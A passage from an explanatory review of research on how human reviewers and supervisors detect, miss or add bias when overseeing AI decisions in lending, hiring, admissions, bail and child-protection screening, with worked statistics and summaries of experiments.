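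Participants were worse at noticing patterns they did not expect. When the panel favoured women by the same margin, the average rating was 1.6, much closer to the midpoint. When the panel treated the sexes alike, participants still leaned slightly towards bias against women, at 2.2. In another version, the panel split women and men just as unevenly between two equally respected departments, which gave participants less reason to look for bias, and the average was again 2.2. Even so, by Singh and colleagues' formula, an auditor would need only about two dozen cases to detect a 75 to 25 split, and these participants had seen 256.

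Doctors seem to have similar trouble noticing a change in a system they use one case at a time. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds with help from an AI. The AI's accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60, then 50, then zero. Afterwards, only 12.5 per cent of participants mentioned that it had become less reliable, and the figure rose to 37.5 per cent when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. The study concerns accuracy rather than fairness, but a decline confined to one group of patients would presumably be harder to notice, because fewer cases would show it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect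 such faults, with tools that track how results shift across subgroups.

### What a single file can prove

One case is sometimes enough to prove discrimination, for example when the stated reason for rejecting an applicant is "pregnant". A reviewer can also see from a single file that a rule makes no sense for the job, such as a minimum height for a desk-based post, and suspect that it excludes more women than men.

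A reviewer can recognise a height rule as a proxy for sex because she already knows that women are shorter on average, which other people established by counting many cases. She cannot do the same with a proxy that nobody has heard of, such as a preference for one email provider, or with software that gives her a score and no reason. Where the reason is visible, though, she has an advantage over a supervisor who monitors many decisions, since the supervisor may know that women fare worse without knowing why. It makes sense for the reviewer to name the rule and for the supervisor to count whom it affects.

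A reviewer who can rerun the software has a better test. She can copy the file, change only the applicant's sex and compare the scores. If the threshold is 0.75 and the file scores 0.73 as a woman's and 0.77 as a man's, she has shown with one case that the applicant's sex decided the outcome. This is in effect the same test as the experiments with matching CVs, but on software instead of a recruiter.

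This test can miss bias. If the lender keeps sex out of the model, changing the applicant's sex won't change the decision, even if the model penalises career gaps that mostly women have. The reviewer could remove the career gap too, but then she has to decide what else in the file would have been different if the applicant had been a man, and there is no obvious place to stop.

Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024), in *Taming the AI Monster*, propose a more general version. Their invented example is a university employee, Unica, who oversees software that scores applicants for a PhD programme. The software uses the ranking of the applicant's last university, their grade average and a test result. Unica rejects people below a threshold unless she finds a problem with the score. For each applicant, a monitor generates synthetic applicants with very similar details and searches for one whom the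 software scores very differently. The rule for an actual applicant *i* and any possible applicant *i′* is

$$d_{Out}(P(i), P(i')) \le f(d_{In}(i, i')).$$

Here *P* is the scoring software, *d*<sub>In</sub> measures how different two applicants are, and *d*<sub>Out</sub> measures how different their scores are. The function *f* sets the largest difference in scores that a given difference between applicants can justify. For example, the university might decide that 0.1 of a grade point justifies at most 3 points out of 100. If the monitor finds a synthetic applicant with a grade average 0.1 higher and a score 12 points higher, it alerts Unica, who then decides the case herself.

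Unica needs the synthetic applicants because a real applicant might not have exactly the details that would expose the problem. The function *f* can also allow small jumps while forbidding large ones, which the older approach of Dwork and colleagues could not do because it used a single fixed multiplier. But someone still has to choose all three functions, and that involves much of the same difficulty as deciding who is similar to whom.

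Baum and colleagues explain that the monitor checks for unfairness that the scoring system introduces, and would miss a wrong grade in the file or a prejudiced reading of the score. They also oppose letting the monitor decide automatically, because there may be a good reason to treat two similar people differently.

A single altered file also doesn't establish bias against a group. A model might mark women down for engineering jobs and up for nursing jobs, and still shortlist both sexes at the same rate. To find out whether it disadvantages women overall, the reviewer would have to alter hundreds of files and average the results, which would be worth doing but is a supervisor's work.

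Pooling reviewers' notes also largely solves the shortage of cases. Twenty reviewers who each see 40 files a day get through 4,300 in less than six working days. But the notes have to cover approvals as well as refusals and record each applicant's group in the same way. If reviewers write down only the cases that worried them, nobody can calculate a rate from the notes, however many there are. Somebody also has to collect the notes and add them up. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a compliance officer could monitor the communication between frontline staff and developers, which would at least make one person responsible for noticing if the notes stop arriving.

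### When the totals look fair

A supervisor with good statistics can miss problems that a case reviewer would see. As a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out, equal rates do not guarantee fair treatment of individuals. If a lender wrongly refuses ten women at one branch and wrongly approves ten at another, its approval total for women is the same as if it had made no mistakes.

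A supervisor who compares group totals can also miss bias against a subgroup. Suppose a lender refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants in the following pattern.

| Refused | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 30 of 400 (7.5%) | 50 of 400 (12.5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| 50 and over | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Everyone | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

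A supervisor who compares women with men finds equal refusal rates, and so does one who compares older with younger applicants. Only someone who groups applicants by both sex and age will see that the lender refuses a fifth of older women and no older men.

The remedy is to look at smaller groups, but these soon provide too little data for a statistical test. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how large a disparity must be to count as evidence, given the size of the group. If a model refuses 40 per cent of people overall, a group of ten needs eight refusals to meet the usual 5 per cent standard. Below a certain size, no disparity is large enough. In a group of three, even three refusals fall short, because the probability of that happening by chance is 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the same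 point about rare combinations of characteristics. For applicants in such small groups, a careful reading of the file or an altered-file test may be the only protection.

Combining cases can even reverse a pattern, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose one branch of a lender approves 80 of 100 men and 18 of 20 women, and a stricter branch approves 10 of 20 men and 60 of 100 women. Both branches approve a higher share of women than men. Overall, though, the lender approves 75 per cent of men and 65 per cent of women, because most of the women applied to the stricter branch. A supervisor who saw only the combined figures might order a correction that made matters worse.

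The way a screen presents the totals also matters. *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* (Hsee and Li, 2022) reports that people's judgements of discrimination change with how the data are framed, even when either version contains enough information to work out the other. An approval ratio can make a gap look harmless when the refusal ratio does not, so a supervisor should probably see both.

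### The odds of catching a rare unfair decision

Case reviewers are supposed to catch unfair treatment of the person in the file. One method for assessing how well they do this is signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study how people decide whether a faint signal, such as a tone, is present. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI outputs for unfairness.

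Flagging an unfair decision is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Flagging a fair decision is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The theory separates two things that affect these results. *Sensitivity* is how well a reviewer can tell unfair decisions from fair ones. *Response bias* is how readily a reviewer flags a decision given the same evidence, and the term does not refer to prejudice. A nervous reviewer and a relaxed one may be equally good at seeing unfairness but flag very different numbers of cases.

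Langer and colleagues stress that counting correct detections requires a standard of unfairness. A reviewer who looks for similar people with different results will flag different files from one who looks for decisions made for irrelevant reasons. If the standard is equal refusal rates, a reviewer can't detect unfairness in a single file, because the rates are a property of the whole batch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the EU's AI Act has no specific guidance on what kind or degree of unequal treatment is unacceptable.

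With a standard in place, the formulas are short. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets them out for people who check AI-assisted work:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

*H* is the share of unfair decisions that the reviewer flags, and *F* is the share of fair decisions that the reviewer flags. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A sensitivity *d′* of 0 means the reviewer is guessing. A positive *c* means the reviewer is reluctant to flag.

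Suppose 20 of 1,000 decisions are unfair, and a reviewer flags 60 per cent of the unfair ones and 20 per cent of the fair ones. Her sensitivity, *d′*, is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. She catches 12 unfair decisions, misses 8 and raises 196 false alarms. Only 6 per cent of her flags are correct, mostly because unfair decisions are rare. Changing her response bias does not solve this problem.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Unfair decisions caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Flags that are correct |
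|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity, stricter | 29% | 5% | 6 | 49 | 11% |
| The reviewer above | 60% | 20% | 12 | 196 | 6% |
| Same sensitivity, readier to flag | 80% | 40% | 16 | 392 | 4% |
| Average participant in Jakob and colleagues' first study | 75% | 16% | 15 | 160 | 9% |

The bottom row applies measured ability to these 1,000 decisions. In their first study, Jakob and colleagues found an average *d′* of 1.66 and a slight reluctance to flag. A quarter of the decisions in that study were unfair, so about 60 per cent of the average participant's flags would have been correct. If only 2 per cent of decisions were unfair, the same ability would make 9 per cent of flags correct. Real reviewers might do worse than the participants, who had practised the correct rule until they could predict 18 of 20 decisions in a row, because few lenders or employers have a rule that clear. But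 real reviewers might also do better, because the participants saw only close calls.

It does not follow that the 196 false alarms are a waste of time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the threshold that produces the best results overall:

$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{fair})}{\Pr(\text{unfair})} \cdot \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_H + C_M}$$

β* is how many times likelier the evidence should be under an unfair decision than under a fair one before the reviewer flags it. The *V* terms are the values of correct rejections and hits, and the *C* terms are the costs of false alarms and misses. Here the first fraction is 980 ÷ 20, or 49. If all the values and costs were equal, the reviewer should flag a case only when the evidence is 49 times likelier under unfairness, which would mean flagging almost nothing. Her actual threshold is about 1.4. That makes sense if getting an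 unfair case right matters about 35 times as much as getting a fair one right. When a false alarm costs a colleague ten minutes and a miss costs someone a job, 35 may even be too low.

Accuracy is a poor way to judge a reviewer. One who never flags anything judges 980 of the 1,000 decisions correctly, while one who catches 12 unfair decisions judges only 796 correctly. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that evaluations of AI assistance usually measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, so they don't show whether the software's design has changed how much evidence people demand.

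A month's work may contain only a handful of unfair decisions, and nobody knows which they are, so an organisation that wants to measure its own reviewers can plant test files with known faults. If it plants only a few, a reviewer may well catch them all, and a hit rate of 100 per cent makes *d′* infinite. The standard correction is to add half a hit to the number of hits and one to the number of faulty files, so a reviewer who catches five out of five gets a hit rate of 5.5 ÷ 6, or 92 per cent. The estimate is still unreliable, so the organisation should repeat the test with new files before it concludes that a reviewer is good at the job.

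## Why reviewers of single cases miss bias or add their own

Planted test files can measure how many unfair decisions a reviewer catches, but not whether her corrections narrow the gap between groups, because that depends on which group's refusals she reverses.

### What overrides do to a gap

Suppose a lender's model refuses 10 per cent of applicants in group A and 20 per cent in group B, and a case reviewer checks every refusal. If she approves 30 per cent of the refused applicants in each group, the lender refuses 7 per cent of group A and 14 per cent of group B. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to seven, but the lender still refuses group B at twice the rate of group A.

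The general relation is

$$\text{final ratio} = \frac{r_B}{r_A} \cdot \frac{1-o_B}{1-o_A}$$

where each *r* is the model's refusal rate for a group and each *o* is the share of those refusals that the reviewer reverses. When the two override rates are equal they cancel out, and the model's ratio survives the review intact.

| Refusals reversed (A / B) | Final refusal rates (A / B) | Gap | Refusal ratio, B to A | Approval ratio, B to A |
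|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% / 20% | 10 points | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| 30% / 30% | 7% / 14% | 7 points | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 40% / 20% | 6% / 16% | 10 points | 2.7 | 0.89 |
| 20% / 40% | 8% / 12% | 4 points | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| 0% / 50% | 10% / 10% | None | 1.0 | 1.00 |

If the reviewer reverses 40 per cent of group A's refusals but only 20 per cent of group B's, the refusal ratio rises to 2.7. The gap stays at ten points and the approval ratio hardly changes, so a supervisor who looked only at those two figures would conclude that the review had made no difference.

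She can lower the ratio only by reversing a larger share of refusals in group B than in group A. Whether she should depends on where the model is wrong. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and 20 of the 100 refusals in group A and 100 of the 200 in group B are mistakes. A perfect reviewer would reverse 20 per cent of refusals in group A and 50 per cent in group B, leaving 80 and 100 refusals, a ratio of 1.25. Everyone still refused would have defaulted. A reviewer who reversed 30 per cent in both groups would miss at least 40 of the mistakes in group B, even though she might look even-handed.

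The ratio can also improve because the reviewer refuses more people in both groups. If she reverses 30 per cent of refusals in each group and also turns 5 per cent of approvals into refusals, the final refusal rates are 11.5 and 18 per cent, and the ratio falls to about 1.6. The extra refusals help nobody in group B. They lower the ratio only because they add a similar amount to both rates, and refusing approved people at random would have the same effect.

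### Three tendencies and how to tell them apart

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, describe two forms of it, failing to notice the system's mistakes and following the system without considering contradictory evidence. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats the two as opposites, over-compliance and under-compliance, and reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice mainly when it agrees with one's prior beliefs or stereotypes.

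A reviewer with strong automation bias rarely overrides the model, so the final decisions have nearly the same ratio as the model's. One with strong algorithm aversion replaces the model's ratio with her own, which may be better or worse. Selective adherence makes override rates differ between groups, usually to the disadvantage of the stereotyped group.

An organisation can't tell from its override rate whether it has any of these problems. If reviewers reverse 3 per cent of refusals, the model may be excellent, or the reviewers may have stopped reading the cases. To find out which, the organisation needs an experiment that keeps the case the same and changes one thing about the advice or the applicant.

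| Tendency | Comparison that would reveal it | Telltale result |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The same wrong advice, labelled as a machine's or a person's | People let more errors stand under the machine's label |
| Algorithm aversion | The same good advice, labelled as a machine's or a person's | People reject more of it under the machine's label |
| Selective adherence | The same file and advice, with only the person's group changed | People follow unfavourable advice more often for one group |

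Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 Greek teachers for automation bias. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or an AI system. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

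When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it settled on a mark about 1.4 points from the fair one, on average, compared with about 1.6 points for those who thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label added 0.3 points to the error, making it 22 per cent larger. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. With either label, teachers removed only about half of a harsh three-point error, even though they could see the error from the list in front of them.

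The cause of this effect is less certain than the effect itself. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers' belief that the AI was competent, but they asked teachers about this after the grading, and teachers on average rated human graders as more competent than the AI. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though some of these differences between groups may be due to chance.

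The pupils in that experiment had no stated sex or ethnicity, so the experiment does not measure bias against a group. It still matters for lenders and employers, because case reviewers mostly check refusals, and a wrongful refusal is a harsh error. If a model makes twice as many harsh errors about group B as about group A, and reviewers correct half of them in each group, group B is still left with twice as many as group A.

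*Putting a Human in the Loop*, a post by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova on Oxford Law Blogs, describes an earlier experiment that found a similar reluctance to correct machines. They asked 292 students at a Swiss technical university to predict strangers' maths test results from short profiles. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from other people, and the two sources were matched to give almost identical estimates. Students adjusted the model's estimates less often than the human ones. They were also less likely to adjust an estimate when its error was large, whichever source it came from, and their changes reduced accuracy. Unlike the Greek teachers, they had no list of right answers, so they could not easily tell which estimates needed correcting.

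Sele and Chugunova also found that 66 per cent of participants preferred the model to equally accurate people when they had to accept its estimate. Letting participants adjust the estimate raised that share by seven percentage points but did not improve the results.

By contrast, *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found no sign of automation bias in the first of its three Dutch experiments. The 605 participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and they were no more inclined to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence was about as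 strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

The third experiment, on public officials, found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, and it would mean selective adherence depends on what people have recently heard about biased systems.

Algorithm aversion is also hard to establish, because people who ignore good advice from an AI may ignore it from anyone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. An interview published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy distinguishes this overconfidence from "AI neglect", which means acting as if the AI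 were less accurate than it is. An overconfident person can be expected to discount a colleague's advice too. The same participants made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, so a person can give a system's predictions too little weight overall and still rely on them instead of checking.

### Bias that enters through the override

Reviewers can add bias to a model's output without disliking anyone. Green and Chen asked 554 American online workers to estimate the risk that defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again if a court released them. Each worker judged 25 defendants, and some also saw a score from a risk model that the researchers had built. For each defendant *j*, the influence of the score was

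$$I_j = \frac{t_j - c_j}{r_j - c_j}$$

Here *c* is the average estimate from people who did not see the score, *t* is the average from people who did, and *r* is the score. If *c* is 30 per cent, *t* is 37 per cent and *r* is 40 per cent, the influence is 0.7.

When the score was lower than people's unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones, so participants were more willing to raise their estimates for black defendants.

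The direction in which they departed from the score also differed by race. They went above it 30.0 per cent of the time and below it 29.2 per cent for black defendants, compared with 22.0 and 37.2 per cent for white defendants. The override rate was 59.2 per cent for both races, so a court that only counted overrides would have missed the difference. An organisation that monitors its reviewers has to record whether each override went above or below the score.

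Race itself did not explain these departures once Green and Chen controlled for other details. Participants raised their estimates for defendants with more arrests, more convictions or a missed court date. The model had already used all of these, so participants counted them twice, and black defendants had more of them on average. A loan officer could likewise mark an applicant down for a career gap that the software has already counted against them.

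Seeing the score helped overall. Among defendants who had neither missed court nor been arrested again, participants wrongly rated 14.8 per cent as high-risk with the score and 17.7 per cent without it, though the model alone wrongly rated only 10.1 per cent. But participants' ratings of the model's fairness were unrelated to the difference in its error rates between the black and white defendants they had seen. Each participant saw only 25 cases, which gave them little chance of judging its fairness accurately.

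These were lay people, but judges have shown a similar pattern. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Albright of a Kentucky bail reform that set a recommended default according to a risk score. Judges overrode the default with harsher terms more often for black defendants than for comparable white ones. Green and Chen cite an earlier analysis of Kentucky's risk assessments that found no effect on racial disparities. The two findings can both be true, because the first concerns overrides among comparable defendants and the second concerns the change in the overall disparity. Lee and colleagues also cite child-protection workers who narrowed the racial gap in an algorithm's recommendations, so discretion can reduce disparities as well as increase them.

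### Professionals who knew that the model could discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment that comes closest to the work of lenders and employers. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which measured their performance as workers. The researchers also lent them 100 units of money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and measured their performance as borrowers by how much they chose to pay back. Unlike a real lender, the researchers therefore knew how every applicant had performed.

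The researchers used these records to train two models for hiring and two for lending. Each model predicted whether an applicant would be in the top 30 per cent. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score, while the "generic" models also used gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried software designed to correct bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time, so they left both out. "Fair" means only that the models could not use gender or nationality directly, since income or age may have acted as proxies for them.

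Leaving them out reduced accuracy. The generic models were right about 92 per cent of the time in lending and 91 per cent in hiring, while the fair ones were right just under 85 per cent of the time in both. The researchers did not hold back a separate set of applicants for testing, so all four figures may be too high.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants, one after another, and chose one applicant from each pair. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a fair model and 477 to receive it from a generic one. Everyone saw the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Those with AI advice also saw a grade for each detail and an overall grade. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

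The researchers told participants with the generic model that it took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, so nobody had to discover the bias. They told participants with the fair model that relying on it would ensure that they did not discriminate. They also showed participants how much weight the model gave to each characteristic. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans.

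The advice influenced participants only weakly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They would mostly have earned significantly more by following either model throughout, but they earned no more with AI than without it.

Participants relied on the generic model as much as on the fair one, even after the researchers warned them that it was discriminatory, so a failure to notice the bias probably does not explain the result. The models also differed in accuracy, and participants had money at stake, so some may have accepted the discrimination to get a better prediction. Others may have been indifferent to it, and the equal reliance does not distinguish between these explanations. No group used the generic model without a warning, so the experiment cannot show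 whether the warning had any effect.

On their own, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic model, participants discriminated against women and against Italians. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias but does not mention that this bias had favoured women, so most readers would probably assume it had favoured men.

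A model with only a weak influence on people's choices can have this effect because it favours the same group every time. Suppose a model always recommends the man when a pair contains one man and one woman. If people choose the man in 55 of 100 such pairs and the woman in the other 45, the ratio of women to men chosen is 0.82, though no single decision need look suspicious.

Before the choices began, the researchers asked participants which kinds of applicant they favoured. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. These preferences also influenced choices, to the same extent in all three groups. This eases one of Gaudeul and colleagues' worries, that a prejudiced person might use even an unbiased model as a baseline and discriminate more precisely.

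Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, and that they followed the generic model more when it matched their own preferences (selective adherence). The data do show low reliance on the AI, but overconfidence would explain it equally well, because no participant received the same advice from a human. The evidence for selective adherence is also weak, because preferences had just as much influence on people who had no AI to follow.

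The researchers then held interviews and small workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment. The volunteers distinguished their own biases from those of their employer and of society, but saw their job as representing the employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They trusted AI more to process data than to judge people, and doubted that it could rate an interview. They also complained that nobody told them how their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out, and asked for guidance on when to override. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these views are. But a reviewer who puts her employer's wishes ahead of her own sense of fairness is unlikely to reverse a biased refusal unless the employer has said it wants her to.

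### Why advice moves some reviewers and not others

Advice had a much stronger effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). Its 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, shortlisted candidates for 16 occupations. Each screen showed two white men and two men from one other group (black, Asian or Hispanic), all four with CVs of similar quality, plus a fifth man who plainly lacked the qualifications. Participants had four minutes to pick three. They did this once without advice and three times with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderately biased recommendations either matched the rates at which real language models had preferred white candidates or reversed them. Participants learned about the bias only afterwards.

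Participants had to pick three of the four qualified men, so every valid shortlist had either a white or a non-white majority. For well-paid jobs, the majority was white 49 per cent of the time without advice, 90 per cent when the AI recommended only white candidates, and 9 per cent when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI's bias was moderate, the figures were 75 and 25 per cent, almost exactly the AI's own rates.

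The 90 per cent refers to shortlists with a white majority, so it overstates the change in who got a place. White candidates' share of places rose from half to about 63 per cent. A qualified white man had a 95 per cent chance of reaching the shortlist, and a qualified man from the other group had a 55 per cent chance. The ratio of these chances is 0.58, well below the four-fifths threshold, even though the people choosing had treated the groups equally when they decided alone.

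Participants with a low opinion of the AI were still sometimes swayed by its bias. Those who said its recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by 4 per cent on average when a severe bias matched common racial stereotypes, but by 49 per cent when it contradicted them. Participants in Jakob and colleagues' study were also better at noticing bias when it was in the direction they expected. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that hiring experience made a difference, although few of their participants were likely to be professional recruiters.

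Admissions officers at a highly selective American university, by contrast, hardly reacted to the scores they saw. Lee and colleagues worked with the university during its 2022 admissions round, which covered 19,545 applications. They built two models of similar accuracy, trained on slightly different years of past decisions, and chose at random which model's score the officers saw. They used this design because deliberately showing officers a worse score for some applicants would have been unethical. The scores ran from 1 to 10, and the two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73 per cent.

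For those applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effect did not grow consistently with the size of the disagreement, and it was similarly small for under-represented minorities and for applicants whose parents had not been to university.

The result is less conclusive than the size of the experiment suggests. The margin of error runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted, so an effect at the top of that range would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. Every applicant also had a score, so the experiment cannot show what the officers would have decided without one. The most important limitation is that both models were trained on the same university's past decisions. If both underrated the same group, comparing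 the officers' decisions under the two models would not reveal it.

Differences in the other information people had probably explain much of the contrast with Wilson and colleagues. Four similar CVs leave little reason to prefer any candidate, so a recommendation determines the choice. An admissions officer has essays, recommendation letters and the university's priorities, and treats the score as one item among many. The signal was also stronger in Wilson and colleagues' severe version, which recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. When the two admissions scores disagreed, they differed by an average of about two steps.

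A lack of expertise does not explain all the results. The Greek teachers were professionals and had the right answer in front of them, yet they left about half of the harsh error in place. The bankers and recruiters in the Commission's experiment were also professionals, and their choices shifted against women.

Knowledge of the bias may account for some of the rest. Wilson and colleagues' participants did not know their AI was biased and followed it closely, while the Commission's participants knew about the bias and relied on their AI only weakly. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found that a general warning made people less likely to take on an AI's bias. In one of its experiments, 93 per cent of warned participants later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82 per cent of the others. But the Commission's participants relied just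 as weakly on the model that came with a promise of fairness, so knowing about the bias cannot be the whole reason. To settle this, researchers would have to give professionals two equally accurate models, one of them discriminatory, and warn only half of the people who use the discriminatory one.

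## What has made case-by-case review fairer

People who check an AI's output one case at a time have sometimes produced fairer results than the software alone would have. The best evidence comes from a Danish job portal and from child-protection offices in Pennsylvania and Colorado, where staff could find candidates or use information that the software had not shown them. Researchers have also tried changing the review by showing people the AI's bias, asking them to judge each case before seeing its output, or training them, but those results are less convincing.

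### Recruiters who could search for themselves

Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters at the Danish portal Jobindex completed over the 27 months to July 2025. For each job, the software first offered a list of 100 candidates. In 37,070 jobs, the recruiter looked at the list and could then search the CV database for more people. In the other 21,695, the recruiter skipped the list and only searched. The search results hid names, photos, birth dates and gender. The researchers inferred gender from first names. When they tested this method, it gave an answer for 94.5 per cent of people and was almost always right. The trends were the same among candidates who had stated their gender.

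The table gives the disparity ratio for women compared with men. "Top candidates" are the highest-ranked people on the AI's list, equal in number to those the recruiter contacted for that job. They are the people the portal would have contacted if nobody had reviewed the list.

| Group of candidates | Disparity ratio, women to men |
|---|---|
| AI's top candidates, all jobs | 0.699 |
| AI's top candidates, jobs where the recruiter checked the list | 0.710 |
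| Contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Contacted by search alone, list skipped | 0.813 |
| Contacted by search after checking the list | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted in jobs where the recruiter checked the list | 0.854 |

In the jobs where recruiters checked the list, their choices from it raised the ratio from 0.710 to 0.791, and their own searches afterwards produced an even higher ratio. The overall ratio of 0.854 is much closer to the ratio for searches than to the one for the list, so roughly three-quarters of the contacts in these jobs must have come from searching.

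Kaya and Bogers conclude that combining people and AI works better than either alone, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in their table. The combination beat manual search by 0.041, although the paper's text gives the difference as 0.063 (0.876 minus 0.813). Recruiters also chose when to use the AI's list, so the jobs where they checked it were not like the jobs where they skipped it. If the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 over all jobs, the ratio in the skipped jobs must have been about 0.68. That difference of about 0.03 existed before recruiters did anything, and it could account for much of the 0.041.

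The high figure for searches after checking the list may also have an ordinary explanation. If the list is mostly men, a recruiter who has already contacted the suitable men on it will find more women among the people who remain.

Most of the imbalance arose before recruiters made any choice. Recruiters who only searched viewed women's CVs at 0.687 times the rate of men's but contacted women at 0.813 times the rate. Once they had viewed a CV, they were about 18 per cent more likely to contact a woman than a man. For candidates on the AI's list, the figure was about 22 per cent. Kaya and Bogers think that closer attention to each candidate led to fairer choices. The searches and the software may also have returned many men who were poor matches, and recruiters may have rejected them for that reason.

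Differences between recruiters explained only 2.7 per cent of the variation in fairness from job to job, so retraining or replacing a few people would hardly have changed the result. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters resembled each other because they all used the same search engine. An employer in this position should probably examine the search engine before the staff.

Kaya and Bogers call their measure conditional demographic parity, but in the main results the only condition is that a candidate had a CV online that month. They also compared men and women within each of 87 job categories, which partly answers the objection that men and women do different work. Men had the advantage in about 85 per cent of the categories. In childcare, where women had 64 per cent of the CVs, recruiters contacted them at 0.73 times the rate of men. But among candidates for executive and board positions,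 three-quarters of whom were men, recruiters contacted women at 1.39 times the rate of men.

In the jobs where recruiters checked the list, the ratios improved over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters learned to work with the software. But the AI's own list also became fairer, although nobody retrained the software. A change in the CVs or the jobs therefore seems at least as likely an explanation.

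It is not known whether a fairer contact list led to fairer hiring, because Jobindex has no record of whom employers chose. Jobs with a higher ratio had a very slightly higher share of positive responses (a correlation of 0.067), so there is no sign that contacting more women meant contacting less interested people.

### Child-protection staff who knew more than the score contained

Staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of official records into a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will end up in care is high enough, the tool marks the report for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

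For a time, a technical fault fed wrong data into the tool, so staff saw some wrong scores. This gave researchers an experiment that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores staff saw with the correct ones for 11,802 reports. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of the reports whose correct score was higher, but only around 30 per cent of the others. Their suspicions were mostly sound. Among the reports they investigated in that range, the agency opened a case for more than half of the underrated ones and for 15 per cent of the rest.

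Staff also closed 34 per cent of the reports that the screen marked as mandatory, and 43 per cent of those marked by mistake. They could do this because they had heard the call and could open the original records, which were still correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* raises the question of whether new staff, who have only worked with a score, would do as well.

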